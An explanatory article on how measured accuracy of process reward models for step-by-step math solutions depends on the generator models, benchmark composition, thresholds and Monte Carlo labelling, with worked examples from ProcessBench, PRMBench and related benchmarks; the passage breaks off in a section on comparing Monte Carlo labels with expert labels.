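# How evaluations of process reward models depend on the model that wrote the solutions

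## What a process reward model is and how its accuracy is measured

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning as a series of steps. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model trained to score each step, whereas an outcome reward model gives a single score to the whole solution. Developers use PRMs to pick the best of several solutions, guide a search through possible next steps, filter training data and reward a model during reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys these uses. A PRM is one kind of verifier. The term also covers a general-purpose language model that is prompted to check the work without special training. For both kinds, measured accuracy depends a good deal on which model wrote the solutions in the test.

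A short example comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first error. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote the solution. The scores in the last column of the table are invented examples of what a PRM returns.

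| Step | What the solution claims | Expert label | PRM score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360° | correct | 0.98 |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208° | correct | 0.97 |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | first error | 0.08 |
| 3 | Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | none | 0.30 |

Step 2 has a sign wrong: cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, and the right answer is 152. Each score is a function of the problem and the text so far:

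score of step i = R(problem, steps before i, step i)

The identity of the model that wrote the steps is not among the inputs.

Step 3 is hard to label because it is a true statement about cosines derived from a false one. Zheng and colleagues leave such steps unlabelled because their correctness is open to dispute. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) count every step that derives from a mistake as wrong in *Hard2Verify*, a later test set of olympiad-level proofs. A PRM that gives step 3 a high score therefore loses marks only under the *Hard2Verify* convention.

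There are also two views of what a score should mean. Liu and colleagues separate labels for correctness (whether the step is right) from labels for value (how likely the step is to lead to the right final answer). Researchers usually estimate value with Monte Carlo labels, which they get by having a model finish the partial solution many times. If the score measures value, step 2 might deserve a middling score, provided the model that finishes the solution often corrects the mistake.

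### The models behind a reported score

Interpreting a PRM's accuracy figure can involve up to four other language models. The training generator wrote the solutions the PRM was trained on. The test generator wrote the solutions used to measure the PRM's accuracy. The policy model, or policy, is the model whose solutions the PRM will score, select or help to improve once it is in use. If the training labels are Monte Carlo labels, there is also a rollout policy, the model that completed the partial solutions. Some papers use these terms more loosely. For example, Liu and colleagues call any model that generates responses a "policy model", which blurs the distinction between the test generator and the policy.

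*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which supplied much of the later training data, used one model for three of these roles and had no rollout policy. The researchers worked at two model scales, with a single fixed generator at each, and judged each PRM by how well it picked correct solutions from that same generator's output. They deliberately did not train the generator further with reinforcement learning, though they called this a natural step. At the larger scale, where the models derived from GPT-4, human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to create the dataset known as PRM800K.

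Even in this design, the training and test solutions differed. The labellers mostly saw solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, so only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer. The test solutions were sampled uniformly from the generator. Lightman and colleagues also tested their PRM on the same generator's solutions to new exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, where it again beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote.

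Later work used different models to write the training solutions, write the test solutions and serve as the policy. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, whose solutions came from OpenAI's generator, and tested it on solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Their benchmark, ProcessBench, does not involve a policy. *SCAN* (2025) reports a ProcessBench score alongside a selection test, in which the PRM chooses among a policy's solutions, for two policies, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) does the same with three policies: MetaMath-Mistral-7B, MuggleMath-13B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Of these three, only Llama-3-70B-Instruct also wrote solutions for ProcessBench. The two kinds of result in such a paper are therefore not two measurements of the same quantity, because they mostly come from solutions by different models.

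### Accepting and rejecting whole solutions

Most measures need a verdict, so evaluators usually convert a PRM's scores using a threshold. The PRM accepts a solution if no step scores below the threshold; otherwise, the first step below it counts as the predicted error. The choice of threshold also depends on a set of solutions. For two PRMs from the company Skywork, Zheng and colleagues chose the value that worked best on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and applied it throughout. When they instead chose the threshold on olympiad problems, Skywork-PRM-7B's score on those problems rose from 22.9 to 27.1.

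Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, give a clean notation for the rest. A generator G turns a problem x into a distribution over solutions, and r ~ G(·|x) is one draw from it. The verifier's verdict V(x, r) is 1 if it accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it. Then:

TPR = Pr[V(x, r) = 1, given that r is correct]

TNR = Pr[V(x, r) = 0, given that r is incorrect]

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

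The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that a verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so a verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 100%, a TNR of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

"Correct" has two meanings in these formulas. Zhou and colleagues, who studied prompted verifiers and no trained PRMs, call a solution correct if its final answer is right. Zheng and colleagues require every step to be sound. The two definitions differ little on grade-school problems, where Zheng and colleagues' experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions with a right answer. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, they found one in 51.8%. Rejecting such a solution counts as an error under the first definition but as the right decision under the second.

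### Locating the first error

ProcessBench has a stricter measure. The verifier must output the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Let L be the share of flawed solutions for which it names exactly the right step, and P the share of flawless solutions for which it outputs −1. The headline figure is their harmonic mean:

ProcessBench F1 = 2LP / (L + P)

The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored L = 48.0 and P = 90.1 on competition problems from the MATH dataset, so its F1 is 2 × 48.0 × 90.1 / 138.1 = 62.6. F1 is a harmonic mean, so a large gap between the two rates pulls it well below their average. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted as a verifier on grade-school problems, passed every flawless solution but located only 15.5% of first errors. The average of those rates is 57.8, but the F1 is 26.8. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You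 Made* (2026) still uses the same two rates but calls them Error Accuracy and Correct Accuracy.

ProcessBench F1 differs from the standard F1 score, as Pandit and colleagues point out. Standard F1 combines TPR with precision, the share of accepted items that are correct, and precision changes with the proportion of correct items in the test set. ProcessBench F1 does not depend on that proportion, but it does depend on which correct and flawed solutions the test set contains.

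A PRM that locates the first error in a solution also rejects that solution, but it can reject a solution without locating the first error. In the cosine example, a PRM that flags step 1, or one that passes step 2 and flags step 3, rejects a bad solution but gets no credit for locating the error. So for a PRM with a fixed threshold, L can never exceed TNR and can be much lower. Pandit and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained PRM, on both tasks over the same solutions. Its balanced accuracy was 66.8% for judging whole solutions and 41.8% for locating the first error. They also report the harmonic mean for each task, and the underlying rates can be calculated from the two means. This PRM passed about 56% of the flawless solutions in both tasks and rejected about 78% of the flawed ones, but located the first error in only about 28% of the flawed ones.

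Pandit and colleagues are too harsh when they describe such results as well below random guessing, because they take chance to be 50% on each class. In this task, a blind guess at the error's position would be right roughly one time in ten, since their solutions average about nine steps.

*LSR-Ben* (2026), a logic and science benchmark, counts two kinds of verifier failure on flawed solutions. It calls flagging a step before the true error a false positive and passing the true error a false negative. Because both occur on flawed solutions, their rates are not the complements of TNR and TPR. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers prompted verifiers and tool-using agents, the best model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. The two rates correlated at 0.90 across models, so the harder test in this benchmark lowered scores but largely preserved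 the models' ranking.

### Selection and calibration

Lightman and colleagues used none of these measures for their main results. They used best-of-N accuracy. The policy π writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM gives each a single score S, and a checker grades only the highest-scoring one:

best-of-N accuracy = the average over problems x of Pr[the answer of r̂ is right], where r̂ is the solution with the largest S(x, r) among N draws from π(·|x)

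Computing the single score requires a rule for combining the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps are independent. *SCAN* takes the minimum. For the invented scores in the cosine example, the product is about 0.02 and the minimum is 0.08.

Best-of-N accuracy depends on the policy as well as the PRM, and the policy's effect can outweigh the PRM's. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, used one trained PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, to choose among 64 solutions per problem from each of several policies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With Llama-3.2-1B as the policy, accuracy rose from 22.6% for a single attempt to 47.6% for the selected one. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it rose from 79.9% to 85.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the higher accuracy, but Llama-3.2-1B gained more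 from the same PRM, 25 points against 5.5. This fits Zheng and colleagues' warning that the solution generator can heavily affect the reliability of best-of-N results.

The remaining measure takes the scores literally, as probabilities. A PRM is calibrated if, among the steps it scores at 0.7, about 70% go on to a correct answer. Park and colleagues define the target as the probability that a named language model, continuing from the steps so far, eventually reaches the right answer. They estimate it by letting that model finish the solution many times. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins of similar value and averages the discrepancy:

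ECE = Σ over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |mean prediction − observed success rate|

They also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome. A known flaw of ECE is that a predictor that always returns the overall success rate gets a perfect score of zero.

On MATH500, this PRM's ECE was 0.279 on solutions written by Llama-3.2-1B and 0.098 on those written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and most of the error was overestimation. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports that PRMs are still often overconfident. Some calibration error is unavoidable when a PRM has no information about the policy. If one policy would succeed from a given step 90% of the time and another 40% of the time, the PRM receives the same text for both and returns one number, which cannot be right for both. Poor calibration need not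 harm best-of-N selection, though, because it uses only the order of the scores.

### Accuracy as a property of a pair

All these measures have the same form. Let D be the distribution of problems, y(x, r) the label, and m a function that compares the verifier's output with the label. Then

A(V, G) = E[m(V(x, r), y(x, r))], with x drawn from D and r drawn from G(·|x)

The expectation is over problems and the solutions that G writes for them, so accuracy is a property of the pair (V, G), given a set of problems and a labelling rule. We could speak of the PRM's accuracy without specifying G only if the verifier did equally well on every generator's solutions. TPR is averaged over only G's correct solutions, TNR over only its incorrect ones, and best-of-N over sets of N of its solutions, so these metrics also depend on G.

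The generator matters here even when the verifier treats all authors alike. Write p(x) for the share of G's attempts at problem x that are correct, and t(x) for the share of those that the verifier accepts. Then

TPR(V, G) = Σ p(x) t(x) / Σ p(x)

so each problem counts in proportion to how often G solves it. Take one easy and one hard problem, and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions to the first and 50% to the second, whoever wrote them. A generator that solves them 80% and 10% of the time gives a TPR of 86%. One that solves them 95% and 80% of the time gives 72%. Zhou and colleagues remove part of this effect by keeping four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem wherever a generator's 64 attempts allow it. Few test sets can afford that.

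Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify has harder problems, much stronger generators and stricter graders, so the 41-point drop does not measure the effect of the generators alone. A comparison within Hard2Verify comes closer to isolating that effect, because the labelling rule is the same and the problems are very nearly the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a verifier, accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

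## How the mix of generators in a test set shapes the score

A test set with solutions from several generators measures several verifier–generator pairs at once and reports their average. Let Lⱼ be the share of first errors that a verifier locates in generator j's flawed solutions, and let αⱼ be the share of the test set's flawed solutions that generator j wrote. Then

L = Σ αⱼ Lⱼ

Whoever builds the test set determines the αⱼ, deliberately or not. The share of flawless solutions that the reward model passes, P, is also a weighted average over the generators, but its weights differ from the αⱼ because weak generators tend to supply more of the flawed solutions and strong generators more of the flawless ones.

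### One verifier, two error mixes

The verifier in this example and the two generators in the table are invented. The verifier locates 80% of arithmetic slips and 30% of false premises, such as assuming that a triangle is isosceles when the problem does not say so. It passes 90% of error-free solutions, regardless of which generator wrote them.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
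| Arithmetic slips, as a share of its errors | 80% | 20% |
| False premises, as a share of its errors | 20% | 80% |
| First errors located (L) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Flawless solutions passed (P) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ProcessBench F1 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Attempts that are correct | 40% | 90% |
| Accepted solutions that are correct | 67% | 93% |

For the weak generator, L is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70. For the strong one, it is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.40. F1 falls by 24 points, although the verifier has the same skills in both columns. A test set that took half its flawed solutions from each generator would give an F1 of 0.68, which does not match the verifier's score on either generator.

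Real generators differ in the errors they make. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had human annotators go through long solutions by three reasoning models and sort the errors into 23 types. Calculation errors made up 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's errors and 17.9% of those by QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier and smaller model.

PRMs also find some errors more easily than others. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested trained PRMs on separate categories of error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 73.7 on steps that contradict established facts and 60.3 on steps that leave out a necessary condition. These scores combine accuracy on correct and faulty steps, so they are not detection rates, and nobody has estimated the 80% and 30% in the example from data. But the example depends only on error mixes differing between generators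 and detection differing by error type, and there is evidence for both.

### Base rates

The last row of the table gives the verifier's precision, which matters to anyone who uses a PRM to filter training data or to decide which answers to show a user. If p is the share of a generator's attempts that are correct, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR))

We assume for simplicity that the verifier rejects a flawed solution only when it locates the error, so TNR equals L. The verifier accepts 36 of the weak generator's 40 correct solutions and 18 of its 60 flawed ones, so 67% of the solutions it accepts are correct. It accepts 81 of the strong generator's 90 correct solutions and 6 of its 10 flawed ones, so 93% of the solutions it accepts are correct.

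Precision has therefore gone up by 26 points while detection has gone down by 30. Nearly all of the 93% is the generator's doing, since a verifier that accepted everything would reach 90%. Odds separate the two contributions:

odds that an accepted solution is correct = p / (1 − p) × TPR / (1 − TNR)

The second factor measures how much a "pass" from the verifier multiplies the probability that a solution is correct. It is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 for the weak generator and 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 for the strong one. A developer who tracks only precision while the policy improves could easily miss this drop.

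Builders of test sets usually include equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions, which reverses the generators' order by precision. Precision is then 75% for the weak generator and 60% for the strong one. Both pairs of figures are accurate, but a developer needs the unbalanced pair to know what share of accepted solutions will be wrong in use.

### The composition of ProcessBench

Eight of the twelve ProcessBench generators are Qwen models, which wrote 69% of the solutions, and the other four are Llama models. None is a long-reasoning model of the kind that He and colleagues studied.

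Zheng and colleagues took problems from four existing datasets and had one of the twelve generators, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compare each final answer with the reference answer. They then sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers (200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three subsets), partly to keep the weakest and strongest models from dominating. Their counts show that the generators were still unevenly divided between flawed and flawless solutions. On GSM8K, four small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) wrote 138 of the 207 flawed solutions but only 58 of the 193 flawless ones. Qwen2.5-72B wrote 2 of the flawed solutions and 21 of the flawless ones.

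On GSM8K, L mostly measures how well a PRM finds errors by small models, while P mostly measures how well it accepts correct solutions from larger ones. F1 combines the two rates even though they mostly describe solutions from different models. Only two of the flawed solutions in this subset are relevant to a developer whose policy resembles Qwen2.5-72B.

The imbalance also means that authorship alone predicts correctness. Rejecting every solution by those four small models and accepting all others would give a balanced accuracy of 68% on whole GSM8K solutions. On OlympiadBench, where the authors are more evenly spread, the best rule of this kind reaches only 55%. A PRM does not receive the author's name, but writing style could hint at who the author is. There is no evidence that PRMs use such hints, and a rule based on authorship would not help locate the error.

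The test solutions also differ from what a policy would produce in how they are divided into steps. Some generators split their work into many fragments and others into a few dense paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues removed all line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones. This gave the annotators comparable steps to judge. But it also meant that one model set the step boundaries for all twelve generators, whereas a policy in use sets its own, and the boundaries can affect a PRM's scores.

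The other step is removing disputed solutions. Three experts marked each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more when the first three disagreed. They dropped a solution if no three of the five agreed on where the first error was, which removed about 30% of solutions. Disagreement was much more common on flawed solutions to hard problems. The first three experts had agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, compared with 95.9% of flawless GSM8K solutions.

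Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded cases may include especially hard problems. The discarded cases may also include especially subtle errors, which would make the remaining errors easier to find. Suppose, in the invented example, that experts fail to agree on 10% of arithmetic slips and 40% of false premises. Slips then make up 27% of the strong generator's remaining errors instead of 20%, and L rises from 0.40 to 0.44. The benchmark would lose 34% of the strong generator's flawed solutions but only 16% of the weak one's. Zheng and colleagues do not report discards by generator, so the real size of this effect is unknown.

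### Harder problems and stronger generators

Only the GSM8K subset, which has 400 of the 3,400 cases, includes solutions from all twelve generators. A code bug kept Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B out of the MATH subset. For OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, Zheng and colleagues left out four models with low accuracy: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. The table shows how these omissions affect the flawed solutions. The last column gives L for the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K.

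| Subset | Generators | Flawed | Flawless | Flawed solutions by the four omitted models | First errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12 | 207 | 193 | 96 (46%) | 53.1% |
| MATH | 10 | 594 | 406 | 215 (36%) | 48.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 8 | 661 | 339 | 0 | 35.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 8 | 759 | 241 | 0 | 29.8% |

As the problems get harder down the table, the weakest generators drop out. Zheng and colleagues attribute the falling scores to difficulty and conclude that existing PRMs generalise poorly to hard problems. The scores could also fall because PRMs are bad at detecting errors made by stronger models, even if they handle hard problems well.

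A rough calculation suggests that the change of generators is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Suppose that difficulty had no effect, and that on MATH the PRM located 35.7% of the errors made by the generators that remain, the same as on OlympiadBench. To reach 48.0% overall, it would have had to locate about 70% of the errors made by the four omitted models. Such a gap between the two groups of generators is possible but large. The bug makes the required gap somewhat smaller, because the two large models missing from MATH wrote 23% of the flawed solutions on OlympiadBench. Difficulty probably accounts for a good part of the fall, but ProcessBench's published scores are not enough to determine how much.

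The errors also differ between GSM8K and Omni-MATH. Of the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions, 7 still reach the right answer, compared with 259 of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions. A PRM that has learned to treat a right answer as a sign of sound reasoning would therefore lose few points on GSM8K but many on Omni-MATH, whichever model wrote the solutions.

The headline ProcessBench score is a simple average over the four subsets, so each GSM8K solution counts two and a half times as much as a solution from any other subset. This gives extra weight to the subset where small models made most of the errors.

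### How the mix sets the threshold

The GSM8K subset also affects results on the other three, because Zheng and colleagues used it to set the threshold for the Skywork PRMs. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) extends this procedure by using each model's GSM8K results to choose both the threshold and the method of turning scores into verdicts. One method uses the change in score from one step to the next instead of the score itself. In both cases, settings that suit the errors of a few small models also determine the verdicts on larger models' solutions to olympiad problems.

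He and colleagues avoided borrowed thresholds because they doubted that a value chosen on ProcessBench would suit long solutions. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which they divided into sections that each cover one sub-task. They flag a section as faulty if its score falls more than one standard deviation below the mean:

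t = μ − σ

Both μ and σ come from the test set, so the rule adapts to the solutions. But if the scores followed a normal distribution, it would flag about 16% of sections regardless of who wrote them. For a generator with errors in 30% of its sections, the rule could find at most about half of the sections with errors. For a generator with errors in 5%, at least two thirds of the flags would be false alarms. Adding or removing a generator also changes the threshold for all the others, so the same PRM can flag a section in one test set and not in another.

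### Selected errors in PRM800K

PRM800K avoids blending because it has only one generator. Its mix of errors still differs from what that generator would naturally produce, because labellers mostly saw solutions with wrong answers that the current PRM rated highly. Lightman and colleagues began selecting solutions this way in the second of two phases and did so for ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers chose among alternative next steps, and 85.1% of the solutions ended correctly, compared with only 13.2% in the second phase.

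The errors in PRM800K are therefore mostly ones that an earlier PRM missed, so the mix of errors depends on a verifier as well as a generator. For example, out of 100 flawed solutions by the weak generator, the invented verifier misses 16 of the 80 arithmetic slips and 14 of the 20 false premises. Labellers who saw only those 30 solutions would find 53% slips and 47% false premises, although the generator's real mix is 80% and 20%.

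This selection makes sense for training because labels are expensive. In small-scale experiments with a large PRM in place of the human labellers, Lightman and colleagues estimated that it made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as uniform sampling. PRM800K has a more basic limitation as a test set for locating errors, because the solutions in its second-phase test set stop at the first error. A verifier could therefore find every error by flagging the last step. Zheng and colleagues count only 90 complete solutions in the test data that are usable for this purpose.

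### Edited errors in PRMBench

To create the errors in PRMBench, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K so that each contained a specified kind of mistake. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels in nine categories. Eight categories contain errors, with 750 to 758 cases each. The ninth has 165 cases of alternative correct solutions, written by QwQ-32B-Preview.

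Because editing fixes the location of the error in advance, the benchmark needs far less expert labour than ProcessBench. The edited solutions in every category start from the same kind of material, so a difference in scores between categories better reflects the type of error than it would in a collection of natural mistakes. Rare types of error also get as many cases as common ones.

The quality control is lighter than for the human-labelled sets. Five volunteers checked 10% of the cases and judged the edit correct in over 92% of those. If that sample is representative, up to about 500 of the 6,216 cases could have a faulty edit.

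The equal category sizes also mean that the overall score reflects no particular policy. Two of the eight kinds of error, redundant steps and circular reasoning, are failures of simplicity. A redundant step can be true, so a PRM trained to judge correctness isn't trained to give it a low score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 50.4 on redundancy, about the same as random guessing, which lowers its overall score to 68.2. A developer who does not mind redundant steps would want to leave that category out.

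Test sets also differ in where the errors fall. In PRMBench, the first error comes at step 7.8 on average, while in ProcessBench, many errors on the two hardest subsets fall in steps 1 to 5. Song and colleagues found that two trained PRMs, Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B, became more accurate as the error came later in the solution.

Pandit and colleagues object to injected errors because they may not resemble the mistakes that models make naturally. The objection has some merit. In a solution edited to include an error, one model wrote the sound steps and another wrote the mistake, so a verifier might respond to the switch between models. An edited error may also lack the plausible reasoning that leads a model into a natural one. However, if edited errors were as easy to detect as natural errors of the same type, a developer could take the detection rate for each type from an edited benchmark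 and weight it by how often the policy makes that type of error. PRMBench cannot test that assumption because it has no natural errors for comparison.

Song and colleagues compared PRMBench scores with best-of-8 selection for seven trained PRMs, using QwQ-32B-Preview as the policy. The average rank correlation was −0.05. Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest PRMBench score, 47.0, but selected solutions slightly more accurately than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had the highest, 65.5. This is weak evidence against testing PRMs on edited errors, because all seven had selection accuracies between 72.7% and 75.1%, and sampling noise could have determined their order. Best-of-8 also checks only the final answer, so a PRM can succeed without noticing a bad step.

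*Hard2Verify* uses only natural errors, taken from solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Pandit and colleagues kept the resulting mix instead of balancing it. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct, so any estimate of how often a verifier accepts that model's correct solutions is based on four cases.

### Long reasoning traces in UniversalBench

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *AURORA*, argue that ProcessBench does not cover the long solutions of reasoning models, which try an approach, re-examine it and start again. Locating the first error is also a poor test for such solutions, since a model may correct the error later. Their test set, UniversalBench, has 1,849 solutions to 662 problems, with a label for every step. Five of its seven generators write ordinary short solutions, and the other two, QwQ-32B-Preview and INF-o1-π0, write long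 ones.

UniversalBench has the same confound as ProcessBench in a stronger form. Tan and colleagues removed solutions by the less accurate generators for problems from the AIME, AMC and IMO competitions, and solutions by the two long-reasoning models for GSM8K and MATH. Easy problems therefore come with short solutions and most hard problems with long ones, though the olympiad set has both short and long solutions. The table gives their results for six trained PRMs. The ProcessBench column shows average F1, and the other columns show weighted F1 on UniversalBench.

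| PRM | ProcessBench | UniversalBench | Olympiad, short solutions | Olympiad, long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 41.4 | 24.3 | 49.3 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 37.4 | 45.0 | 11.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 28.9 | 61.7 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 68.5 | 74.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.6 | 73.7 | 60.2 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 74.3 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 65.5 |

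Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 17 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K on ProcessBench but 3 points lower on UniversalBench. UniversalBench's long solutions alone don't explain this reversal, because the two PRMs are within about a point of each other on its short solutions from all three problem sources. The change of metric may be responsible, since a weighted F1 over all steps varies with the proportion of correct steps and doesn't require a PRM to find the first error.

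The two olympiad columns are more informative because they use the same problem source and metric but different groups of generators. Five of the six PRMs do worse on the long solutions, with Skywork-PRM-7B dropping 45 points. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B does better by 25 points and moves from last place to fourth. A developer deciding between Math-Shepherd and Skywork would choose differently depending on which group of generators the policy belonged to.

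Even here, the columns differ in more than authorship. The long solutions ran to hundreds of steps, so Tan and colleagues merged every five steps into one, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divided the short solutions into steps by meaning. The proportion of correct steps may also differ between the columns. Universal-PRM-7B, which Tan and colleagues trained on solutions from several generators, including long solutions, has the highest average. That result fits their claim that varied training data helps, though they also designed the benchmark.

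### Scores for individual generators

The olympiad columns split the results by group of generators, but no published table seems to give a trained PRM's error-detection score for each generator. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, from April 2026, still breaks down its ProcessBench results only by problem source, as Zheng and colleagues did. Park and colleagues report calibration error for each policy, but calibration is a different property from error detection. Zhou and colleagues give the fullest breakdown of detection by generator, pairing 15 prompted verifiers with 15 generators, but they cover only verdicts on whole solutions.

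Anyone could produce such a table from ProcessBench without new labels, because the dataset lists the generator of every solution. The estimates would be rough. Across all four subsets, the number of flawed solutions ranges from 63 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 371 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the 95% margin of error for a detection rate near 50% would range from 12 points to 5 points. Pooling the subsets would also confound generator with difficulty again, so a fair comparison must use a single subset. On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.1-8B has 131 flawed solutions and Qwen2.5-72B has 88, enough to detect a difference of about 12 to 14 points between them but not a smaller one. Flawless solutions are even scarcer, with only 19 from Llama-3.1-70B on Omni-MATH.

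## Step labels that depend on which model finishes the solution

Human labels like those in ProcessBench and PRM800K are too expensive for most training sets, so many PRMs learn from Monte Carlo labels instead. These labels depend on both the step and the rollout policy, which is the model that finishes the solution from that step. The scores of a PRM trained on them can therefore also depend on the rollout policy, no matter which models wrote the test solutions.

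### How Monte Carlo labelling works

The usual template for these labels is Math-Shepherd, a labelling method and dataset that Wang and colleagues released in 2023. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues followed it in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which describes PRMs they built for Alibaba's Qwen team. They took about 500,000 problems with known answers and had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each. To label a step, they cut the solution after that step and had a Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct model continue from there eight times. The soft label is the share of the eight completions that reach the known answer. The hard label is "correct" if at least one completion reaches it and "wrong" if none does.

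The table applies this to the cosine problem from ProcessBench, with invented counts.

| Step | Expert label | Successful completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: cosine repeats every 360° | correct | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | correct |
| 1: cos 568° = cos 208° | correct | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | correct |
| 2: cos 208° = cos(−28°) | first error | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | correct |
| 3: cos(−28°) = cos 28° | none | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | wrong |

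In two completions that continued from step 2, the rollout policy corrected the wrong sign and reached the correct answer, 152. The hard labels therefore put the first error at step 3, one step late.

The procedure needs a lot of computation. *SCAN* notes that a ten-step solution takes 80 completions at eight per step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a later method, OmegaPRM, that reduces the computation by using binary search to find the first error. The search needs about four labels for ten steps, but it assumes that labels switch from correct to wrong once and never switch back. If the rollout policy happens to fail in all eight completions from a correct step, the search continues in the wrong half of the solution.

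### Two kinds of label error

Let μ be the rollout policy. Monte Carlo labels are based on the value of a partial solution under μ:

q_μ(x, s₁…s_t) = Pr[μ reaches the right answer to x, continuing from steps s₁…s_t]

The soft label equals q_μ on average. For the hard label,

Pr[hard label is "correct"] = 1 − (1 − q_μ)^K

where K is the number of completions. Whether step t is correct matters only through its effect on μ's chance of success. The next table uses K = 8 and invented success rates.

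| Step | Rollout policy | Success rate | Chance of a "correct" label | Chance that the label is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | weak | 10% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Correct | strong | 60% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Wrong | weak | 2% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wrong | strong | 30% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The weak model fails all eight rollouts from the correct step with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43. The strong model recovers at least once from the wrong step with probability 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94. Switching to a stronger rollout policy almost eliminates labeling errors on correct steps but makes them much more common on wrong steps.

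Sampling more completions does not solve the problem. With K = 64, the weak model would almost never mislabel the correct step, but it would label the wrong step "correct" 73% of the time, up from 15%. Soft labels get closer to q_μ as K grows, but q_μ is 0.10 for the correct step under the weak model and 0.30 for the wrong step under the strong one. A dataset that mixes the two rollout policies this way would therefore rank the wrong step above the correct one.

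Labeling errors also accumulate along a solution. If μ succeeds 30% of the time from each of five correct steps, the chance that all five get a "correct" label is 74%. In the other 26% of cases, at least one of these correct steps gets an "incorrect" label.

Requiring two successes instead of one may catch more wrong steps, but it raises the chance of mislabelling a correct step with a 30% success rate from 6% to 26%. Zhang and colleagues tested different thresholds on three million training samples and found that performance fell as the threshold rose. They also found little difference between hard and soft labels on unfiltered data, though hard labels did better after they removed doubtful cases.

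### Label errors measured against human labels

*SCAN* compares Monte Carlo labels with the experts' labels on all 3,400 ProcessBench solutions. Four rollout policies, two Llama and two Qwen2.5-Math models, finished the solution eight times from each step. They also attempted each problem 16 times from the beginning, which gave an estimate of how often each model could solve it.

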